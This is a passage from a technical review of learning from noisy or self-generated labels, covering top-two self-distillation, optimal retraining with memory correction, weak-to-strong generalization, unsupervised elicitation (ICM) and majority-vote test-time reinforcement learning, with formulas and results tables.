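Jeong and Chung's alternative, which borrows from partial-label learning, trains one new model with a target of one half for each of the teacher's two most probable classes. They proved that this corrects every label if, within each true class, the correct label is the most common by any margin.

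If a photograph of a cat is mislabelled "dog", the teacher's top class is "dog", because of that label, and its second is "cat", the most common label among similar photographs. The target gives each of these classes one half. For a correctly labelled cat, the top class is "cat" and the second is whichever wrong label is most common. "Cat" therefore gets one half in the target of every cat photograph, while each wrong class appears in only some of the targets. Averaging over similar photographs breaks the mislabelled photograph's tie in favour of "cat". With only two classes, every target would be one half each, so the method would be useless.

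Jeong and Chung tested this on CIFAR-100 by training only the last layer of a pretrained 34-layer network. The noise was symmetric, and the noise rates are the shares of labels that were wrong.

| Labels wrong | First model | Two rounds | Four rounds | Top two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 51.17% | 52.88% | 52.71% | 52.03% |
| 75% | 47.65% | 49.96% | 50.34% | 50.38% |
| 80% | 42.74% | 44.76% | 45.25% | 47.46% |
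| 85% | 35.31% | 38.32% | 38.42% | 42.20% |

Most of the benefit of repetition came in the second round. Top-two targets did slightly worse than repeated rounds at 70% noise but clearly better at 80% noise and above, and the results with asymmetric noise were similar. Accuracy remained far below the theorem's 100%, since real images of one class are not all equally similar. A later version of the work, *Rethinking Self-Distillation* (Jeong and Chung, 2025), also emphasises that top-two targets save computation, because a single round with them matches or beats many ordinary rounds.

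### The best way to combine label and prediction

Full retraining discards the given labels, and agreement-based retraining discards examples whose label and prediction conflict. In *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining*, Javanmard, Das and colleagues (2025) asked which combination of the given label and the prediction produces the most accurate classifier in the next round.

Their main model again has two classes, with labels flipped at random with probability f, but the features are x = yμ + z, where z varies in every direction. Because z also varies along μ, the classes overlap. They analyse the limit in which the number of examples n and the number of features d both grow while their ratio stays fixed.

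Let s be the current classifier's score for a training example, positive for class +1 and negative for class −1. Within each class, s follows a bell curve with mean m or −m and variance v. If π₊ and π₋ are the shares of the two classes, the best target is

g = 2 / [1 + (π₋/π₊) × (f/(1 − f))^ŷ × exp(−2ms/v)] − 1

The formula gives a posterior probability rescaled to run from −1 to +1. By Bayes' rule, the odds of class +1 are the ratio of class shares, π₊/π₋, times exp(2ms/v) for the score, times a factor for the label. The label factor is (1 − f)/f for a label of +1 and f/(1 − f) for a label of −1. If q is the resulting probability of class +1, the formula reduces to g = 2q − 1, which is the expected value of the true label.

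No target gives the next classifier higher accuracy than this one. That accuracy depends on the targets g only through the ratio E[gy]² / E[g²], which is large when the targets align closely with the true labels y relative to their size. Because the targets use only the given label and the score, E[gy] equals E[g(2q − 1)]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the ratio is therefore at most E[(2q − 1)²], and a target proportional to 2q − 1 reaches this limit.

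In the first section's example of a photograph labelled dog, let cat be +1 and dog be −1. The prediction of 0.7 for cat and an error rate of 20% gave a posterior of 0.37 for cat, so the best target is 2 × 0.37 − 1 = −0.26, which weakly favours dog. Full retraining would use +1, and agreement-based retraining would leave the photograph out.

### Memory correction

The formula is valid only if the score and the label are separate pieces of evidence. After ordinary training they are not, which leads to the double counting described in the first section. Javanmard and colleagues remove the overlap with two correction terms taken from approximate message passing, a family of algorithms with roots in statistical physics. Each round computes new weights w′ from the targets g and the old weights w, and then new scores:

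w′ = (1/√n) Σ g(i) x(i) − C w

s(i) = (1/√n) x(i) · w′ − (d/n) g(i)

The constant C is the average rate at which the targets change when the scores change.

In the first round the targets are the given labels and C is zero, so only the correction term (d/n) g(i) matters. Without it, the score of example i is a sum of contributions from all the training examples, including example i itself. Example i's own contribution is ŷ(i) times the squared length of x(i), divided by n. With d features of variance 1, the squared length is about d, so the example's own label moves the score by about d/n towards that label, and the correction subtracts this amount.

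The effect can be large. With 1,000 examples, 800 features, f = 0.3 and a vector μ of length 1.5, the other examples move an example's score towards its true class by 1.5² × (1 − 0.6) = 0.9 on average, and its own label moves the score by 0.8 towards the given class. On a mislabelled example the two nearly cancel, leaving an average of 0.1 towards the true class. The standard deviation is 1.08, so the classifier gets only 54% of these examples right. With the correction it gets 80% right, the same as on new data.

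In later rounds, the old weights and the targets computed from them also depend on the training data. The term C w compensates for this dependence. Javanmard and colleagues explain that the corrected procedure behaves, in the limit, like one that draws a fresh set of inputs in every round.

Their formulas let us compare the three kinds of target in this example, assuming equally common classes and one round of corrected retraining.

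| Targets | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|
| Given labels (first classifier) | 79.8% |
| Predictions only | 85.6% |
| Labels that agree with predictions | 86.3% |
| Best combination | 87.5% |

Even a classifier that knew μ exactly would reach only 93.3%, because the classes overlap.

Of the simpler rules, agreement works better while the classifier is poor and the labels still add useful evidence, and predictions alone work better once the classifier is good. In this model, training on predictions alone lowers accuracy whenever the first classifier is less accurate than the labels. With f = 0.1 in the example, 90% of the labels are correct but the first classifier reaches only 88.5% accuracy, and full retraining lowers that to 88.2%.

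Javanmard and colleagues warn that even optimal retraining can harm a model that is already good. In their equations, this can happen only if the starting model is better than one trained on the given labels alone, for example because it was trained on extra data. If the starting model was trained only on the given labels, optimal retraining cannot make it worse, because the possible combinations of labels and predictions include using the given labels alone.

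They also solved a second model, in which the features determine the probability of each class through a known function. When that function is a sharp cutoff, so that the features fix the true label, the best target always has the same sign as the given label, but it shrinks when the label adds little information to the classifier's prediction. The correction term has the opposite sign here and carries part of the old weights into the new model, so the targets need to supply only the new information. The rule for mixing labels and predictions therefore depends on how the rest of the training procedure uses past predictions.

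### Tests on images

For real images, Javanmard and colleagues trained a linear layer on features from a pretrained 50-layer network. The two tasks were detecting pneumonia in medical images and telling pho from ramen in photographs. Their practical method, BayesMix, fits two bell curves with separate means and variances to the logits and puts them into the same posterior formula. The table shows average accuracy over three runs after ten rounds of retraining.

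| Task and labels flipped | First model | Predictions only | Agreed labels | BayesMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, 45% | 64.58% | 68.06% | 70.03% | 71.42% |
| Pho or ramen, 45% | 58.13% | 62.60% | 64.87% | 76.60% |
| Pho or ramen, 40% | 67.53% | 74.60% | 79.87% | 83.00% |
| Pho or ramen, 35% | 73.20% | 79.27% | 86.00% | 85.33% |
| Pho or ramen, 30% | 79.47% | 83.13% | 87.33% | 85.40% |

BayesMix was well ahead on the soup task at the highest noise rate, although its standard deviation there was 6.0 points. Its lead on the pneumonia task was smaller than the variation between runs. After one round, it was the worst of the three methods on both tasks at 45% noise. At noise rates of 35% and below, the agreement method did better than BayesMix even after ten rounds.

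A rule that is optimal in theory can perform worse here for several reasons. Real logits need not follow bell curves. BayesMix applies the formula to ordinary logits, without the memory correction, so an image's own label can count twice. It also needs the flip rate, which the experimenters knew because they had flipped the labels themselves.

### Learned features, regular errors and class overlap

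All three analyses keep the features fixed. In a deep network, the features adapt to the labels and can draw mislabelled images towards the class of their wrong label, as Fan and Li found. Averaging over similar images would then combine images that share the same wrong label. The results apply most directly to a new final layer on a pretrained network, which is the set-up used in the image tests by Jeong and Chung and by Javanmard and colleagues.

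These models also assume that label errors depend on, at most, the true class. Suppose a small group of cats looks unusual and annotators label 70% of them dog. If the cats' features mainly resemble one another, self-distillation will average their labels and relabel the remaining 30% as dogs too. The top-two targets would be half cat and half dog for the whole group, which does not strengthen the mistake but gives no way to correct it. The optimal formula would treat each label as wrong with the overall probability f, and so would trust these labels far too much.

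Das and colleagues, like Jeong and Chung, assume that every input has one right answer that can be determined from its features. Takanami and colleagues point out that pseudo-labels inevitably contain errors when classes overlap. Javanmard and colleagues include overlap in their main model, but they measure only accuracy, which does not show whether the targets preserve the class probabilities of ambiguous images. Hard predictions erase these probabilities, while posterior targets from a well-calibrated classifier preserve them on average.

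## Language models trained on labels from weaker models or from themselves

A pretrained language model has learned to predict text from an enormous body of writing before it is trained for a particular task. Much of what the task requires may already be in its weights, so even faulty labels could be enough to bring it out. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this by training large models on labels from much smaller ones. They wanted to know how people might one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so they used the small models in place of human supervisors.

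### The performance gap recovered

For each task, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a small pretrained model on true labels, which means that they continued its training on that task. This model, the weak supervisor, labelled new examples, and they fine-tuned a large model, the student, on its labels. They also fine-tuned the large model on true labels to see how well it could have done. Their measure of success compares the three accuracies:

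performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (large model trained on true labels − supervisor)

In one of their smaller tests, AlexNet, an image network from 2012, scored 56.6% on ImageNet and supplied the labels for a classifier built on a much better network's features. The classifier reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when trained on true labels. It therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet's score and the score with true labels, or 42%.

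The main tests used models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute ranged over seven orders of magnitude. Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but the margins varied widely. On 22 language datasets converted to yes-or-no questions, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with the weakest supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. The share was near zero on chess puzzles with the weakest supervisors, and only about 10% for predicting which of two chatbot responses a person would prefer. Fine-tuning on labels from very weak supervisors made some chess students less accurate than the same model with no fine-tuning.

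### The auxiliary confidence loss

To discourage students from copying mistakes, Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards confidence in the student's own answer:

L = −(1 − α) Σ w(k) log p(k) − α Σ h(k) log p(k)

Here w is the supervisor's soft label, p is the student's prediction, and h is p turned into a hard yes or no. Combining the two sums gives the target (1 − α) w(k) + α h(k), so this is hard bootstrapping with a weight of 1 − α on the given label.

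The method differs from ordinary bootstrapping in two ways. The threshold for a "yes" is set so that exactly half of the examples in each batch exceed it, instead of being fixed at 0.5. If a student leaned towards "yes" on every question, half of its hard predictions would still be "no", which guards against it learning to give every question the same answer. There is also a warm-up, in which α rises steadily from zero over the first 20% of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

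Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.2, a large student gives it 0.7, and the threshold is 0.55. Plain fine-tuning would pull the student down towards 0.2. Halfway through the warm-up, α is 0.375 and the target is 0.625 × 0.2 + 0.375 = 0.5, which pulls the student down less strongly. Once α reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 = 0.8. If the student still favours "yes" by then, training raises the probability it gives that answer.

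A weight of 0.25 on the given label is far below the 0.8 that Reed and colleagues used. In the bootstrapping example, any weight below one half let the network keep its first guess, whether right or wrong. Such a low weight makes sense only if the student's guesses are better than the labels, which is plausible for a large pretrained model with a much smaller supervisor.

The results fit that condition. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly reduced accuracy for smaller students, and it had little effect or did harm when supervisor and student were close in size. It also failed on some datasets where larger models did worse even with true labels.

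The threshold assumes that the experimenter knows how common each answer is. It made little difference on most datasets but a large difference on a few, and related confidence losses did badly on very unbalanced data. Different remedies worked best for the other two tasks. Performance on chess improved when a chain of intermediate models each labelled data for the next larger model. Preference prediction improved when the student first trained on the text of the conversations, without any preference labels.

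Burns and colleagues also tried a target proportional to the product of the two models' probabilities. Bayes' rule would give this target if the answers were equally common and the models were independent sources of evidence. Their independence is doubtful because both models had the same pretraining data. Training on this target beat plain fine-tuning on two language tasks but did much worse than using the confidence loss.

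### How far students copied errors

Students trained without the confidence loss agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer, although they had more capacity to fit the labels. The confidence loss reduced agreement mainly on questions that their supervisors got wrong.

Copying also grew during training. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell before the student had seen any example twice. The student can't yet have been memorising individual labels, so it was probably learning the supervisor's regular mistakes. On the language tasks with large gaps between supervisor and student, stopping at the best moment would have raised the share recovered by about 15 points with plain fine-tuning and about 5 with the confidence loss,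 but finding that moment requires true labels.

Two experiments varied how easily the student could copy the supervisor's errors. In one, the supervisor was a linear classifier on some of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce it exactly, and the student hardly improved on it. In the other, the experimenters replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, and the student was much more accurate than its labels.

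In the other experiment, each question included the supervisor's answer, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Students then recovered 0.2% of the gap with plain fine-tuning and 4.6% with the confidence loss, compared with around 20% and 80% on the original questions. This may be the more realistic case for human supervision. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, which makes human mistakes easy to copy.

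### When a student corrects its labeller

A weak model gives the same wrong answer every time it sees the same input, whereas most theories of label noise treat errors as random. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains how a student trained on the weak model's labels can correct such errors using neighbouring inputs, which for text could be paraphrases. If a wrongly labelled review has many correctly labelled paraphrases, a student that treats paraphrases alike can't copy the mistake without also getting the paraphrases wrong.

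Their bound applies to one true class at a time. Let e be the share of its labels that are wrong and d the share that the student disagrees with. The expansion, c, measures how well the correct labels reach the wrong ones. If the student is right on a share u of the correctly labelled examples, those examples must have neighbours among more than c × u of the wrongly labelled ones. For a student that always gives neighbours the same answer, and subject to limits on u and d, the true error is at most

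d + e (1 − 1.5c)

This is below e whenever d is less than 1.5 × c × e, so the student is then sure to improve on its labels. High expansion also makes a perfect fit impossible for such a student, because a student that agreed with every label would copy every error.

Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews. The labeller was a crude rule that marked a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" appeared more often. The student was a linear classifier on features from a pretrained sentence model. They estimated the expansion with machine-written paraphrases.

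| True class | Labels wrong (e) | Expansion (c) | Student disagrees with label (d) | 1.5 × c × e | Student's true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.848 | 12% | 14% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.497 | 29% | 25% | 35% |

The condition holds for negative reviews, where the student removed most of the errors, and fails for positive ones, where it did slightly worse than the rule. The student's features matter as much as the labels, because a classifier that only counts words could reproduce the rule exactly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible".

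Later theoretical work also finds that the type of error is decisive. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analysed a small network learning from a simpler one and found that, with plentiful data, the student corrects label errors early in training, but further training can undo this. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its framework, a student trained on weak labels does not converge on the right answers even with unlimited data.

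Some recent methods try to select which weak labels to trust. *Trust Functions* (2026) learns to do this from the supervisor's internal activations, and reports that confidently wrong labels can seriously harm the student's training when the new data differs from the supervisor's training data. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) instead retrains the student on the examples about which the student is most confident, which leaves its confident mistakes in place.

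### Searching for labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed the supervisor altogether. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels D that maximises

U(D) = a × Σ log P(y(i) | x(i), all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

P is the probability the pretrained model assigns to label y(i) of example x(i), given the other examples and their labels. The constant a, usually 50, balances the two terms. Simple rules define what counts as a contradiction, for example that two different answers to the same sum can't both be right.

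In the paper's illustration, the model has to label four claims as true or false:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The rules require exactly one true claim in each pair, which leaves four of the sixteen possible labellings. Two of these apply a single idea to both pairs. One marks the second and fourth claims true, and the other marks the first and third. The model's concept of "harmless" makes the second-and-fourth labelling more probable.

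Trying every labelling is impossible for a large dataset, so ICM builds the labelled set step by step. It starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled examples, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes also keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on. A drop of 5 has a 61% chance of acceptance at the first step but only about 2% by the thousandth. ICM can also return to examples it has already labelled. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on one task fell only moderately.

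In ICM, the model predicts each example's label without seeing that label, so the label doesn't count directly as evidence for itself. It still does so indirectly, because it influences the other labels that later help to predict it.

### Results and failures of ICM

The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning Llama 3.1 models on labels from three sources. The reference labels are the official ones, except for Alpaca, where each comes from a single human annotator. GPT-4o is a commercial model from OpenAI.

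| Task | Reference labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, judging solutions to maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA, spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Alpaca, choosing the better response | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Guessing which blogger is male | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

Without fine-tuning or labelled examples, the same models scored only 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca, even with a highly optimised prompt. Human annotators scored 60% on the blog task.

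Wen and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with reference labels randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. Models that read ICM's labels as examples always did better than models that read the corrupted ones. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, many of the remaining errors are probably ones the model would have made anyway. Such errors do less harm than random ones, but training will not expose them.

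ICM did no better than chance on a task designed to defeat it. The "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, a preference the model could not have inferred. Without the rule against contradictions, the search almost always ended by giving every example the same label on Alpaca, but seldom did so on TruthfulQA.

At a larger scale, Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, then used those labels to train a reward model, which scores an assistant's answers. The base model was Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. With the same number of high-quality human labels, the reward model was better on average. It scored 66% on two hard test sets where most reward models were close to chance. Assistants trained with the two reward models did about equally well overall, but the ICM version was stronger on chat and safety and weaker on maths and code. Another reward model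 scored the assistants, so this comparison doesn't directly measure what people would prefer.

### Rewarding the majority answer

A model can also label questions by voting. *TTRL* (2025) introduced a method in which a model answers each question many times, the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and training makes the responses that reached it more likely. The paper found gains even in models that had already been through compute-intensive training in reasoning. But if seven of sixteen responses give the same wrong answer and only six give the right one, training reinforces the wrong one, and the right answer may eventually stop appearing, after which no vote can recover it. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this kind of decline during training, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels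 in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to further work that documents failure and collapse. In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) checked the rewards during training and found that most errors were rewards for wrong answers. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) improved results on competition maths by weighting the votes by the model's confidence in each step of its reasoning, but that confidence comes from the same model.

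### Coherent but wrong labellings

Logical rules cannot stop a model from settling on a consistent set of wrong labels. In the example of the four claims, labelling lying and hacking as the more harmless options breaks no rule, and each label supports the other. Only what the model learned about harmlessness in pretraining counts against this labelling. ICM therefore uses the human writing in the pretraining data as outside evidence, and it has no protection where that writing supports the wrong labels.

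In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability under the pretrained model. Their example has two questions about sauces, one for burgers and one for chips. Mayonnaise has a probability of 30% on each question, below the leading answer's 35%. But choosing mayonnaise for both has a joint probability of 30%, compared with 17.5% for any of the other likely pairs. Maximising coherence can therefore mean rejecting the most likely answer to each separate question, which helps if the model has learned the right connections between questions and does harm if it has not.

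They proved that, when some trusted labels are available, favouring coherent answers gives a lower bound on accuracy. The bound is higher when the pretrained model assigns higher probability to the true answers, and it guarantees nothing without trusted labels. Extending this result to purely unsupervised methods such as ICM relies partly on a conjecture. They also observed that pursuing coherence too aggressively made the search settle on a narrow set of answers too early, so they stopped it sooner.

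The most prominent pattern in the data may not be the one the user wants. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) added a character who agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, and the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead.

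The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about maths. Canavan and colleagues tested a less compute-intensive procedure instead of ICM itself. It repeatedly feeds a model's labels back to it as examples, and had produced labels of similar accuracy in earlier work. The researchers warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, because these methods are most useful where nobody has true labels to check against.

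Labels from a related task can help, though not reliably. Canavan and colleagues combined unsupervised methods with true labels for an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, but this only partly solved the problems. Training on cases where the majority is wrong seems more promising. Shen and colleagues used a limited set of labelled questions to train a model that corrects the voting rewards, emphasising wrong majorities and correct minorities. Their method beat plain voting in every configuration they tested. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) trained a judge on labelled data for models that answer questions about images. Rewards that included the judge's score beat rewards for agreement by 8 to 17 points on average, and the advantage extended to benchmarks the judge had not been trained on.
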